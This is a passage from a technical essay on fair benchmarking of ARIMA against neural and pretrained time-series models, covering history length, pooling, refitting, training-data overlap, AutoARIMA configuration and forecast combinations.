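Order selection also causes part of the loss. On three non-seasonal processes with 24 observations, AutoARIMA's error was 10–14% higher than that of an ARIMA model given the true orders and left to estimate only the coefficients. An evaluator who must restrict ARIMA to short windows could therefore recover some accuracy by choosing the orders on the training period, though ARIMA would then benefit from data outside the window.

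These results may not fully apply to hourly data. A 24-month window holds two yearly cycles, while a 360-hour window holds 15 daily cycles. A window-fitted ARIMA should therefore lose less on ETTh1 than the monthly figures suggest, if it models the daily cycle.

### Learning curves

Earlier work also found a dependence on history length, but in the opposite direction. Statistical methods beat machine learning in a 2018 study of the monthly M3 series, which average 118 observations. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) argued in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* that this result held only for such short histories.

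Cerqueira and colleagues collected 90 series from several fields and cut each to 1,000 observations. They compared five statistical methods, including ARIMA and ETS, with five machine-learning methods. Each method trained on the first 18 observations of a series and predicted the 19th, then trained on 19 and predicted the 20th, and so on to the end. At every step, they ranked the ten methods on each series and averaged the ranks over all 90 to produce learning curves. The statistical methods ranked better on small samples, but the machine-learning methods overtook them as the sample grew.

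The design is fair in that every method refits on the full past at the same times, but its scope is limited. None of the five machine-learning methods, which include a random forest and Gaussian process regression, is a neural network. Every input is limited to the last ten values, and ranks don't show how large the differences are. Above all, each method learns from one series at a time.

In the 2026 truncation experiment, short histories favour the neural forecasters. The two results are compatible because a flexible local model, trained only on the series at hand, has too little data when that series is short, whereas a pretrained model's parameters have already been estimated from other series and it needs the history only as input. The advice that neural models need a lot of data was good for local models in 2019. Pretrained models also need a lot of data, but it can come from other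 people's series.

### What pooling gains and loses

Whether a network should get credit for learning from other series depends on what pooling does. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, compare local with global methods and argue that, contrary to a common worry, a single function can in principle suit a mixed collection of series. Two series with different pasts are different inputs, and one function can return any output for each, so a global model can reproduce whatever forecasts a set of local models makes.

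This holds when the function takes the whole past as input. If it takes only the last M values, two series may match on those values but differ earlier. Two local models could then give different forecasts for them, but the global model must give the same forecast for both. A global model therefore needs a longer memory than the local models it replaces.

The gain from pooling is protection against overfitting. Suppose there are K independent series with N effective observations each, errors lie between 0 and 1, and the local method picks from |Hᵢ| candidate functions for series i. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on new data satisfies

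E_out < E_in + √[ (log(|H₁| · |H₂| · … · |H_K|) + log(2/δ)) / (2NK) ]

where E_in is the average error on the training data. A global method has the same bound with a single candidate set J in place of the product. Take 1,000 series of 100 observations, three candidate functions and δ = 0.05. The local method in effect chooses from 3¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and the square root is about 0.074. For a global method with the same three functions it is about 0.005. Put another way, the global method could choose from 3¹⁰⁰⁰ functions before its bound became as loose as the local one. This is the theoretical reason why a network with many parameters can be safe on a large collection while a separate ARIMA for each series overfits.

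For autoregressive models, the rule allows a global model as many lags as all the local models have together. With 24 lags per local model, the seven ETTh1 channels would justify 168 lags in a pooled model, and a thousand series would justify 24,000, more than anyone would use. The benefit of pooling should therefore be much smaller on ETTh1 than on Traffic, which has 862 sensors. The bound also assumes independent series, but the seven ETTh1 channels come from one electrical transformer and aren't independent, which should reduce the benefit further.

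For a single series, a local method has a better guarantee than a global method with the same candidate models, because it can fit that series without compromise. All of these guarantees are worst-case bounds, and a method with a better bound may not forecast better. Montero-Manso and Hyndman's experiments do support the theory, though. Plain linear autoregressions, pooled over each benchmark collection and given no information about seasonality, were competitive with automatic ARIMA and ETS while using far fewer parameters in total.

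Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026) explain why a pooled model needs its long lookback in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* They split the task into identifying the process that produced the input and forecasting that process. They simulated 1,000 series, each from a different process in which the next value depends only on the last two. A small recurrent network trained separately on each series came close to the lowest possible error with a window of two values. The same network trained on all the series together needed a much longer window, because two values aren't enough to tell the processes apart.

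A lookback of 360 or 512 steps does not unfairly favour a network, because the network may use much of that window to identify the series, which a local ARIMA model has already done during fitting. Shortening the network's window to the few lags that ARIMA uses would handicap the network, and limiting ARIMA's fit to the network's window would handicap ARIMA.

### How often to refit

Refitting at every forecast origin is the textbook procedure, and it is often why evaluators give up on ARIMA. The evidence suggests they can refit far less often, at least on stable data.

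Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, tested schedules for models fitted to one series at a time, ranging from full reselection and re-estimation at every review to no changes. They used two large sets of monthly and daily series, with exponential smoothing as the main example. Intermediate schedules, such as re-estimating certain parameters while keeping the form of the model, gave similar or better accuracy with much less computation. Popular machine-learning methods showed the same pattern. Spiliotis and Petropoulos count re-estimation as "updating", whereas an update in Nixtla's software leaves the parameters unchanged.

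Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, trained ten global models, five neural networks and five other machine-learning models, on two retail datasets: daily Walmart sales for 28,298 product–store pairs and weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. Each test period lasted a year. The forecast origin moved forward one step at a time, and the models forecast 28 days ahead on the daily data and 13 weeks ahead on the weekly data. Zanotti varied the gap between retrainings from one week to the full year. Between retrainings, the models forecast from each new origin with their old parameters.

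Accuracy hardly changed with less frequent retraining, except for one method, CatBoost. Even without any retraining for a year, the loss was under 5%. On the weekly data, retraining less often produced a statistically significant improvement. On the daily data, the quality of prediction intervals fell steadily as retraining became less frequent, though the loss was negligible when the gaps were short. Matching the refitting schedules closely is therefore more important when comparing intervals than when comparing point forecasts.

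Zanotti attributes the stable accuracy to stable demand, without strong trends or shifts in pattern. In ETTh1, by contrast, oil temperature drops by more than one training standard deviation between training and test, so keeping parameters fixed may reduce accuracy more there, especially for an undifferenced ARIMA. A quick check is to score one channel with parameters fitted once and again with regular refitting before choosing the refitting schedule for the other channels.

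The refitting studies don't justify the single-forecast setup, because every schedule in Zanotti's experiment gave the models new data. Withholding new observations is a much bigger change than keeping the coefficients fixed.

### A setup for each question

If the question is which forecaster would serve a user better, each model should get everything a competent user would have at the forecast origin. For ARIMA on ETTh1, the evaluator should choose the orders on the first 11,520 hours, since the order-selection program needs no separate validation period, then feed in every later observation and re-estimate the coefficients on the full past at intervals. Monthly refits over the four test months would take 28 fits for the seven channels, compared with 19,495 for refitting at every origin. The network should get all the related series available and a lookback tuned on the validation period.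 Once its settings are fixed, the evaluator can retrain it on the first 11,520 hours too, and then monthly like ARIMA. If retraining takes too much compute, freezing the network is defensible, but the table should then also include an ARIMA model with frozen coefficients.

If the user's series will be short, the test histories should be short too. A sensible table would report results for several history lengths, as Ebrahim and colleagues did, because either kind of forecaster can do better depending on the length chosen.

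To test which kind of model learns more from the same data, the comparison starts with one channel. Both models are fitted to its 8,640 training hours, their specifications are chosen on the validation period, and their parameters are then frozen. At each of the 2,785 forecast origins, ARIMA receives every observation up to that point and the network receives its lookback window. The network has 8,185 training examples, which is enough for a small linear model but possibly too few for a transformer. If a transformer forecasts poorly for that reason, that is a legitimate finding about it.

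Training the one-channel network again on all seven channels, with a newly tuned lookback, measures the effect of pooling. The difference in error between the two networks is the effect of the extra series, and the difference between the one-channel network and ARIMA is the effect of the model. It also helps to fit a linear autoregression pooled over the same seven channels, which shows how much of the gain needs a neural network.

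Pretrained models belong only in comparisons that address the user's question. TimesFM-3 can't be restricted to 8,640 hours of data from one electrical transformer, because its weights were already trained on other series. ARIMA should still get its full history in such a comparison. A separate column can show its scores when fitted only to the input window, for readers whose own series have little history. It is also necessary to check whether the test series were in the pretrained model's training data.

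## Check what a pretrained model has already seen

An ARIMA model fitted only to data from before the forecast origin cannot have used the test values. A pretrained model may have used them even if its input stops at the origin, because its developer already trained it on a collection of series that the evaluator did not choose and often cannot inspect. Developers build these collections from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks.

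### Three kinds of overlap

Suppose the test uses the oil temperature in ETTh1, recorded between 2016 and 2018, and the pretrained model dates from 2025. In the worst case, the model's training data included the test months. The model may then have memorised part of the answer, and its score will be better than users can get on real forecasts, where the training data can't include the months being forecast.

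In a milder case, the collection included ETTh1 only up to the start of the test months. The comparison on ETTh1 is then not badly distorted, because the network and ARIMA have both learned this electrical transformer's daily and yearly patterns from the same hours. But the result may not carry over to new series. Developers usually present such scores as "zero-shot", meaning that the model had no training on the series it forecasts. A firm with its own transformer can fit ARIMA to its own history, but it may get worse forecasts from the pretrained model than the table suggests, because the model has not seen that history.

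The remaining case is harder to spot because the collection may not contain ETTh1, only a neighbouring town's load or the region's weather over the test months. If a cold spell raised demand across the region, a network trained on the neighbour's readings can recognise the days before it and correctly forecast what follows. This inflates the network's score, and ARIMA has no access to the same information.

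### How common overlap is

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 pretrained models published at leading machine-learning venues. For each model, they sorted every dataset into one of three roles: pretraining only, split by time into training and test parts, or reserved for testing. They found 401 datasets, of which only 6%, or about 24, had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. ETTh1 is not among those 24 because Lag-Llama was pretrained on it, yet other developers use the ETT collection as a zero-shot test.

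Dataset names don't reliably show whether a model's training data overlaps with a benchmark. The electricity dataset in most long-horizon papers is called "Electricity" in two archives and "ECL" in a third. Chronos was trained on solar output from all American states at five-minute and hourly steps. A popular benchmark tests on the Alabama data, taken from another repository and partly at other time steps. Meyer and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to compare the values themselves, allowing for rescaling and resampling.

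The 6% figure applies to a comparison of all 22 models. An evaluator comparing ARIMA with one or two of them needs to check only those models' training lists, which leaves far more datasets to test on. Developers reported overlap with 28% of the 100 forecasting tasks in *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) for Moirai 2.0, 10% for TimesFM 2.5 and none for Chronos-2.

### How much overlap changes scores

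The best-known measurement is by Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) in *GIFT-Eval*, a benchmark built at Salesforce. They trained Moirai from scratch without the benchmark's data and compared it with the released version, which had been trained on some of that data. Meyer and colleagues, who put the overlap at 0.1%, averaged the results and found that the released model's mean absolute percentage error was lower by 8 points at short horizons, 15 at medium ones and 29 at long ones. The difference was 4 points for the smallest version of Moirai and 34 for the largest. Errors on these datasets are very large, and the 29-point difference is between about 125% and 96%.

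These averages are rough. Six of the 36 pairs of errors behind them appear twice, under different datasets and horizons, which looks like a copying mistake. On taxi data at the medium horizon, the released model did worse than the retrained one at all three sizes. The two versions also trained on different collections, so overlap may not explain the whole gap. It is also unclear which kind of overlap the experiment measures. Meyer and colleagues write that the released model had trained on test data, while Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, say the overlap was with the benchmark's training portions.

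Yang and colleagues ran a tighter test with rain gauges. Chronos's released training files contain daily rainfall from one group of American gauges but not from other gauges in the same national network. Yang and colleagues matched 299 windows from 2010–2014 to the training files value by value, and compared Chronos's forecasts for them with its forecasts for 300 windows from the other gauges in the same years. All four sizes of Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges they had trained on. Five checkpoints from three other model families, whose published training lists include neither group, also did worse on those gauges, so the gauges are probably harder to forecast. After an adjustment for difficulty, any hidden advantage from training on a gauge is at most about 5–6% of Chronos's error, measured as the loss that Chronos minimises in training. However, the test could reliably detect only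 an advantage of 11.5% or more, so this evidence is not very precise.

The advantage may be small because Chronos rarely trained on the same stretch of data twice. Yang and colleagues estimate that each day of a gauge's record appeared in about 1.2 training extracts. They tested the effect of repetition by continuing to train several models on rainfall data into which they had copied certain windows a known number of times. The largest Chronos forecast the copied windows detectably better after 8 to 10 exposures and a smaller Chronos after 20, but the smallest Moirai showed no detectable improvement even after 320. One version of TimesFM needed about 10 exposures, and it also improved on windows it had seen only as near-copies or blends. The rain-gauge result may therefore not hold for a dataset that appears in several archives under different names, because a developer who pools those archives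 may train on many copies.

Training on related series that cover the test period can greatly reduce a model's test error when the series move closely together. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid. A model trained on bus, road and train ridership forecast metro ridership, which it had never trained on. Its mean absolute error was 248 when the training data ran through the test period and 439 when the data stopped before it.

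Nearly every training series in Madrid resembled the target, so Meyer and colleagues tested a case where few did. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices but not the S&P 500, and then forecast the S&P 500 through the crash of 2020. When the data for the seven indices ran to December 2020, the mean error up to 1 May was 190, compared with 217 when the data ended in December 2019. The model trained on the longer data did better in eight of ten runs. After 1 May the two models performed equally well. No one has measured this effect in a released pretrained model, where related series make up a much smaller share of the training data.

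### Simulated series

An evaluator can rule out all three kinds of overlap by generating the test series, as Ebrahim and colleagues did with nine artificial processes. But the model may still have trained on similar series. TimesFM-3's training data include synthetic series, some with the same sort of autoregressive and seasonal structure as those processes. Ebrahim and colleagues looked for an effect of this familiarity and found that TimesFM-3's advantage over AutoARIMA was 4–6% larger on the processes that no classical model matches. Familiarity could explain the difference, but so could ARIMA being the wrong model for those processes.

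Familiarity doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. Synthetic series are common in pretraining, yet Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues found in *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) that Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto all flattened plain exponential growth.

The larger weakness is that simulated results may not transfer to real data. On four measured features, simulated series from Ebrahim and colleagues' basic design resembled fewer than half of 1,000 sampled monthly M4 series, and those from a version with random parameters resembled about three quarters. They also used the nearest simulated series to predict how TimesFM-3 would do against AutoARIMA on each real series, but the predictions had almost no correlation with the actual results (0.06).

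### Data recorded after training ended

Testing on values recorded after the model's training data end removes both the first and third kinds of overlap. Ebrahim and colleagues did this with FRED-MD, a monthly database of American economic indicators. They took the 101 series that were complete from 1990 to June 2026, gave every method the 240 months ending in December 2024, and forecast the 18 months from January 2025 to June 2026.

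AutoARIMA had the lowest mean MASE, 0.540. TiRex and the classical combination both scored 0.556, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.607. The difference between AutoARIMA and TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant, and their medians were close, 0.411 and 0.426. A few series raised TimesFM-3's mean because it extended recent movements, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, much too far. Two of the other pretrained models, TiRex and Chronos-2, came out during the 18-month window. With the window restricted to November 2025 onwards, AutoARIMA was still first, at 0.722, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.857, ahead of only the naive forecasts.

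This is decent evidence that pretrained models have no general advantage on economic series with 20 years of history. However, it comes from one forecast origin, and many economic indicators rise and fall together, so the 101 series carry less information than 101 independent series would. The test also relies on Google's model card for evidence that TimesFM-3 had not trained on the test values. The model came out on 31 August 2026, two months after the last test value, but the card dates its latest real-world data to November 2023.

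On other kinds of data, pretrained models still lead after the same precaution. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, forecast seven groups of series from 1 January 2026 onwards. Pretrained models were ahead on five groups, Theta ranked first on electricity, and no method stood out on exchange rates. The largest gain was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.073 against 1.499 for Theta, the best classical method. Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that every model predates 2026, but that can't be true of TimesFM-3 if it appeared in August, so their test relies on the same documentation.

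Wikipedia visits are also the largest part of TimesFM's training data, so the model had seen this type of series before, though not the 2026 values. To test whether this mattered, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the pretrained models with each other on identical series. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia data but only 0.09 places better elsewhere. Familiarity probably helps, but it seems to explain little of the lead over classical methods, since Chronos-2 scored 1.106 on the weekly data, almost as well as TimesFM-3. Some of the rest of the lead may come from setting up the classical models without a yearly cycle on weekly data.

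Comparing a pretrained model's error on an old dataset and a new one does not reliably measure leakage, because the data may also have changed. On the rain gauges, Chronos's error was lower on windows from June 2024 onwards, which it cannot have trained on, than on 2010–2014 windows from the same stations, because the rainfall had changed. ARIMA can serve as a control, since it has not trained on the test values in either period. If a pretrained model beats ARIMA by 20% on the old data and by 5% on the new, overlap becomes a serious possibility, though the series may also have changed in a way that suits ARIMA.

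Live tests go further by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of carbon-intensity forecasts for Nordic electricity, separates the two designs. Its main test covers hours after the models' release, but the forecasts were made after those hours had passed. A separate log records forecasts made while most of the target hours were still to come. The log also prevents an evaluator from adjusting settings after seeing the results. Live tests can be slow, since a test of monthly forecasts 18 steps ahead would take a year and a half.

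### Private training data

A developer can also pretrain on data that no benchmark contains. Olivares, Wolff and colleagues (2025) did this in *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models*. They trained several networks on 1.58 billion of Amazon's own retail series, plus synthetic ones, and tested them on 15 public competition datasets. AutoARIMA and a combination of statistical models outperformed the best pretrained models by 8.2% on a score for probabilistic forecasts and by 20% on MASE.

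Olivares and colleagues left TimesFM, which had trained on M4, out of that result, and its scores suggest why. On the monthly, quarterly and yearly M4 series, its error was 20–31% below that of the better statistical method. On the ten datasets outside M4, it ranged from 16% below to 35% above. Chronos-Bolt had also trained on M4, yet it did worse than ARIMA on the monthly series. The original Chronos was trained without the last 18 months of those series. If Chronos-Bolt was trained the same way, its training data included their earlier values but not the test values.

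Because the data is private, nobody outside the company can check it. The networks in this study were also Amazon's own versions, trained mostly on shop sales and then applied to economic and tourism data. The results are therefore weaker evidence about the models that users can download, which were trained on a wider mix of data.

### Self-reported overlap

For models that already exist, an evaluator mostly has to rely on what developers disclose. *fev-bench* requires anyone who submits a pretrained model to state, for each task, whether any part of the dataset at the same frequency was in the training data. The rule covers the earlier part of a series as well as its test values, and the benchmark replaces a model's scores on overlapping tasks with those of Chronos-Bolt. Shchur and colleagues regard self-reporting as the only practical option for a public benchmark, because detecting overlap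 from a model's behaviour remains unsolved. The rain-gauge study supports this view, since four detectors that worked on heavily repeated copies did no better than chance on gauges known to be in Chronos's training files.

The rule has gaps even when everyone is honest. It ignores related series, and it doesn't count a daily version of a series as overlap if the model trained on the hourly one. Meyer and colleagues argue that this should count because both versions share trends and seasons. Developers can also miss overlap in their own work. Meyer and colleagues found that an hourly traffic dataset appears to be in both TimesFM's training data and its reported test results.

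Fresh datasets temporarily make evaluators less dependent on developers disclosing their training data. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built 98 forecasting tasks from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. Once such a collection is public, later models can train on it, and evaluators must again ask developers what data they used.

### Learning from other series in advance

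Pretrained models are meant to learn from many series in advance, much as a statistician who has worked with electricity data for years brings that experience to a new meter. This is a legitimate advantage on familiar kinds of series. If a user wants to forecast Wikipedia traffic, a model trained on a decade of Wikipedia traffic offers a real benefit, and an in-use comparison should count it. The score shouldn't be presented as evidence about unfamiliar data.

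A pretrained model may have trained on the test values, or on related series from the test period. Forecasters have neither in practice, so any gain from them disappears when the model goes into use. Training on earlier parts of the test series is harmless if users will forecast those same series, as with official economic statistics, but misleading if they will forecast private ones.

An evaluator comparing ARIMA with a pretrained model should check the model's documentation and record, for each dataset, whether the training data included the test values, earlier values from the same series, or related series from the test period. If the documentation doesn't include this information, the evaluator should write "unknown". The main result should come from data recorded after the latest date in the documentation, and results on older datasets should go in a separate table. If the model is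 meant for series unlike its training data, the test should also include data from a field that the documentation doesn't list.

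## Give the statistical models a proper setup

AutoARIMA can forecast seasonal data badly even with the full history and a clean test period if the user doesn't set the seasonal period or the program selects a non-seasonal model. These mistakes are easy to miss because the program still returns a forecast.

### How AutoARIMA chooses a model

The user supplies a series and its seasonal period m, the number of steps in one season. The program works out the rest, following the sequence of steps that Hyndman and Khandakar set out in 2008.

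The program starts with differencing. If the seasonal pattern is strong enough, it sets D to 1 and replaces each value with its change from one season earlier. It then runs a unit-root test, which checks whether the series wanders without returning to a fixed level. If it does, the program takes an ordinary difference and tests again, up to a maximum of d = 2.

With d and D settled, the program fits four starting models, from one with no autoregressive or error terms up to ARIMA(2,d,2)(1,D,1)ₘ. It scores each with the corrected Akaike criterion, where lower is better:

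AICc = −2 log L + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

L is the likelihood, a measure of how well the fitted model explains the data. k is the number of estimated coefficients, including the variance of the errors, and n is the number of values left after differencing. The first term measures fit, and the other two penalize extra coefficients. The penalty for each extra coefficient is much larger on short series. Going from k = 3 to k = 4 adds 2.1 points when n = 188 and 4.7 points when n = 12.

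The program then tries the neighbours of the best model so far. Each neighbour differs from that model by a change of 1 in one order, a change in p and q together or P and Q together, or the addition or removal of the constant. The program switches to a neighbour whenever one has a lower AICc and stops when none does. AICc can't compare models with different differencing, because they are fitted to different data, so the search can't correct a wrong initial choice of d or D.

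StatsForecast, the Python package that Ebrahim and colleagues used, also limits the search. By default, p and q can be at most 5, P and Q at most 2, and the sum of all four at most 5. This leaves 96 combinations of orders, and the stepwise search fits only some of them.

Analysts can also make these choices by hand. Menculini, Marini and colleagues (2021) did so in *Comparing Prophet and Deep Learning to ARIMA in Forecasting Wholesale Food Prices*, which forecasts next week's average price of rice, Gorgonzola and cured ham at an Italian wholesaler. They took logarithms, differenced once based on a unit-root test, read likely values of p and q off autocorrelation plots, and kept the model with the lowest BIC, a criterion similar to AICc. They sensibly fitted ARIMA on the training and validation years together, since BIC needs no validation data.

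But their ARIMA had no seasonal terms, and its only input was the price. Their networks had nine inputs, including the product's cost, the number of customers and two columns encoding the week of the year. The best network's lead over ARIMA therefore combines the effects of the network and its extra inputs. ARIMA can also take most such inputs as regressors.

### The seasonal period

In StatsForecast, the default seasonal period is 1, which turns off the seasonal terms. On hourly data, AutoARIMA can then use at most the last five values (after any differencing) and the last five errors, so it can't use the value from the same hour yesterday. Its forecast follows the current movement for a few hours and then settles towards a level or a straight line.

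Hewamalage and colleagues regularly find errors in papers at leading AI conferences, including some that won prizes. One common error is using non-seasonal benchmarks for long-term forecasts of seasonal series.

Ebrahim and colleagues' experiments show how much the seasonal period affects forecast accuracy. On simulated monthly series with 24 observations, the seasonal naive forecast had a MASE of 1.09 with the correct period of 12. A common test for seasonality needs at least three cycles, so it classified these series, which cover only two, as non-seasonal. The forecast then repeated the last value, and its MASE rose to 4.26.

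It is fair to tell the statistical models the period even though TimesFM-3 receives only the raw values, because anyone with monthly data knows that it is monthly. When Ebrahim and colleagues also gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as sine and cosine inputs, its error rose in seven of eight seasonal settings.

Electricity load has daily and weekly cycles and usually a yearly one, but a seasonal ARIMA model can handle only one seasonal period. The usual fix is to add sine and cosine waves for the other cycles as regressors and fit ARIMA to what remains. The ARIMA model that beat Informer in the 2022 rerun used this method.

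### Too few seasons

Supplying the period is not enough if the history is short. The best evidence for this is a simulation by Ebrahim and colleagues. They generated 7,200 series, 200 from each of nine known processes at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 steps), and forecast the next 12 steps of each. They fixed the protocol before producing any forecast and left the statistical programs on their default settings.

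For five of the processes, an ARIMA or ETS model is exactly right. A sixth has an ARIMA-type mean but a changing variance. None of the statistical models fits the other three, which are a sudden jump in level, growth that levels off, and sporadic demand with many zeros.

The table gives the mean MASE on one of the five, a seasonal ARIMA(1,0,0)(1,1,0)₁₂ whose yearly pattern drifts over time.

| Months | Seasonal naive | AutoARIMA | AutoETS | Theta | Mean of the last three | TimesFM-3 |
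|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.029 | 2.284 | 3.602 | 4.146 | 3.084 | 1.321 |
| 48 | 1.021 | 1.014 | 1.720 | 1.944 | 1.395 | 1.295 |
| 96 | 1.005 | 0.886 | 2.407 | 2.910 | 1.839 | 1.124 |
| 200 | 1.053 | 0.886 | 1.085 | 4.155 | 1.700 | 1.161 |

AutoARIMA is much more accurate than TimesFM-3 with four or more cycles of data. With two cycles, TimesFM-3's error is 42% lower because AutoARIMA chose only non-seasonal models, most often ARIMA(2,0,1), whose forecast soon flattens out. The software caps the seasonal orders P and Q at a third of the number of complete cycles, rounded down, so both must be zero with two cycles. The cap doesn't affect seasonal differencing, but AutoARIMA never chose that either. The R version failed in the same way.

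AutoETS can do badly even on data from a seasonal exponential smoothing process, which it is designed to model. Given 24 observations, it chose a non-seasonal form every time and scored 3.03, worse than the seasonal naive forecast (1.14) and TimesFM-3 (1.15).

An evaluator can catch this by printing the chosen orders and counting how many seasonal series received a seasonal model. An automatic model that is much less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast is another warning sign. Forcing D = 1 may help, since it turns the model into a seasonal naive forecast with corrections. Even when Ebrahim and colleagues supplied the true orders at 24 months, 156 of 200 fits did not converge.

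AutoETS's score of 2.407 at 96 months has a different cause. R's forecast package scored 1.04 on the same 200 series. The Python optimiser chose a seasonal smoothing parameter near zero, which keeps the yearly pattern fixed, while R chose a high value, which lets the pattern change over time. Anyone running only the Python version would have blamed exponential smoothing for a numerical failure. The two packages' AutoARIMA scores were almost identical at 96 months (0.886 and 0.891), so the bug would have been hard to suspect without a second package. However, comparing AutoETS with the seasonal naive score of 1.005 would have revealed it.

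### Results across the nine processes

TimesFM-3 had the lowest mean MASE in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length. A statistical method had the lowest in the other 20, and in ten of those it was AutoARIMA. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method. AutoARIMA's worst ratio was 2.22, on the seasonal ARIMA process with two cycles, or 1.62 if the two-cycle cases are excluded.

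At short horizons, this is a decent argument for TimesFM-3 when a user has thousands of mixed series and no time to inspect them, but at steps 25 to 48 AutoARIMA had the smaller worst ratio. The argument is weaker for a single well-understood series with plenty of history.

On sporadic demand, a model can win because of the choice of baseline and error measure. TimesFM-3's MASE was 22–27% lower than that of the best general-purpose statistical method. But about 70% of the values are zero, and the forecast that minimizes absolute error is the median, which is at or near zero. Forecasting zero at every step gave a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 at all four lengths, even though a shop that relied on that forecast would always be out of stock. The statistical methods did better on squared error.

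### Combinations

Statistical models fail in different places, and a user seldom knows beforehand which one will fail. The standard answer is to average several of them. For one value y, with forecasts f₁ to fₘ and average f̄,

(f̄ − y)² = mean of (fᵢ − y)² − mean of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of an average forecast equals its members' mean squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. It is therefore never larger than the members' mean squared error, and the gap grows as the members disagree more. The average's absolute error is also never larger than the members' mean absolute error, but disagreement does not always make it smaller.

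The fan shop's seasonal naive forecast had an MSE of 12.25, and its "last year plus 3" forecast had an MSE of 1.75. The two forecasts differ by 3 fans in every quarter, so each is 1.5 fans from their average. The MSE of the averaged forecast is the mean of the two MSEs minus 1.5², or 7 − 2.25 = 4.75. This is lower than the mean MSE of 7 but higher than the MSE of the better forecast, which the shop could not have identified at the time.

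How well a forecaster appears to do depends a good deal on whether the comparison includes a combination of statistical models. Ebrahim and colleagues also tested 1,000 monthly M4 series from up to three origins each. TimesFM-3 had a mean MASE of 0.914 and was significantly better than Theta (0.970) and AutoETS (0.951). It did not differ significantly from AutoARIMA (0.923) or from the average of the three statistical models (0.907). A paper whose only statistical baselines were Theta and AutoETS could have reported a clear win for TimesFM-3.

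A single model can be a stronger opponent than a combination, because an average becomes less accurate when one member fails badly. Theta failed badly on the seasonal ARIMA process, where the combination's MASE at 200 months was almost twice AutoARIMA's. Theta estimates one fixed yearly pattern from the whole history, but the pattern in this process drifts. Across the simulation, TimesFM-3 won 27 and lost 3 of its significant comparisons with the combination, but won only 11 and lost 9 against AutoARIMA. Ebrahim and colleagues had predicted that the combination would be harder to beat. A results table should therefore include both the combination and AutoARIMA.

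### Statistical models on competition data

Olivares and colleagues make the strongest recent claim for statistical models, reporting that these models beat networks pretrained on private data by 8.2% in sCRPS, a probabilistic score, and by 20% in MASE. The statistical models were AutoARIMA and the average of four models: ARIMA, ETS, a version of Theta and complex exponential smoothing.

CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, judges a whole predicted distribution instead of a single number. Let Q(q) be the value that the forecast expects the outcome to stay below with probability q. The score is

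CRPS = 2 ∫ [ q · (y − Q(q))₊ + (1 − q) · (Q(q) − y)₊ ] dq, for q from 0 to 1

where (x)₊ is x if it is positive and zero otherwise. A distribution that is too wide or in the wrong place raises the score. For a single-number forecast, CRPS is just the absolute error. The scaled version, sCRPS, adds up the scores over all series and steps and divides by the sum of the absolute actual values. The shop's seasonal naive forecast missed by 13 fans in a year with sales of 109, which gives 0.119.

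The results table is much less one-sided than the headline. The table below shows seven of its 15 datasets. The second column gives the better score of the two statistical methods, and the third gives the lowest score among Olivares and colleagues' own networks. The last two columns cover four models from other developers, which Olivares and colleagues label "not zero-shot" because they could not rule out that the models were trained on competition data.

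| Dataset | Statistical | Own networks | Moirai, TabPFN or Chronos-Bolt | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.135 | 0.130 |
| M3 monthly | 0.095 | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.089 |
| M3 yearly | 0.144 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.144 |
| M4 monthly | 0.096 | 0.095 | 0.101 | 0.066 |
| M4 yearly | 0.115 | 0.121 | 0.106 | 0.091 |
| Tourism monthly | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.155 | 0.085 |
| Tourism yearly | 0.128 | 0.116 | 0.103 | 0.167 |

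At least one outside model beats both statistical methods on 12 of the 15 datasets, or on 8 without TimesFM. Excluding these models is reasonable where they trained on the test series, as TimesFM may have done with M4, but it also removes most of the cases where the statistical methods lose.

The published 8.2% gap looks too large even against the paper's own networks. The table's "Best" column for those networks doesn't always hold their lowest score. It lists 0.101 on M4 monthly, where PatchTST scored 0.095, and 0.133 on M4 yearly, where PatchTST scored 0.121. If each dataset is weighted by its number of series, the gap between the statistical methods and the "Best" column is about 8%, close to the published figure, but it falls below 3% when each row's lowest network score is used instead.

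Olivares and colleagues' claim that no network has the lowest MASE on any dataset is harder to support, because in their table PatchTST beats both statistical methods on nine of the 15. Those nine include the daily, monthly, quarterly and yearly M4 data, which contain about 95% of all the series. On average, weighted by number of series, PatchTST's error is about 5% lower than that of the better statistical method for each dataset. Some scores in the text also differ from those in the table, so the two may come from different versions of the experiment. Their MASE also divides by the naive forecast's error in the test period, whereas the usual MASE divides by its error in the training period.

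Statistical models were clearly ahead on monthly and quarterly tourism data and on most of M3, and close to the networks on M4. That is still a good result for methods that learn from one series at a time, but it does not show a general lead of 8% or 20%.

Olivares and colleagues are more convincing about other people's baselines. They found that, in the paper that introduced Moirai, the model beat ETS by 94% on hourly M4 data but lost to it by 77% on quarterly tourism data. Such a large swing suggests that something was wrong with some of the ETS runs, and a missing daily season could explain the 94% gap.

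### Equal effort on both sides

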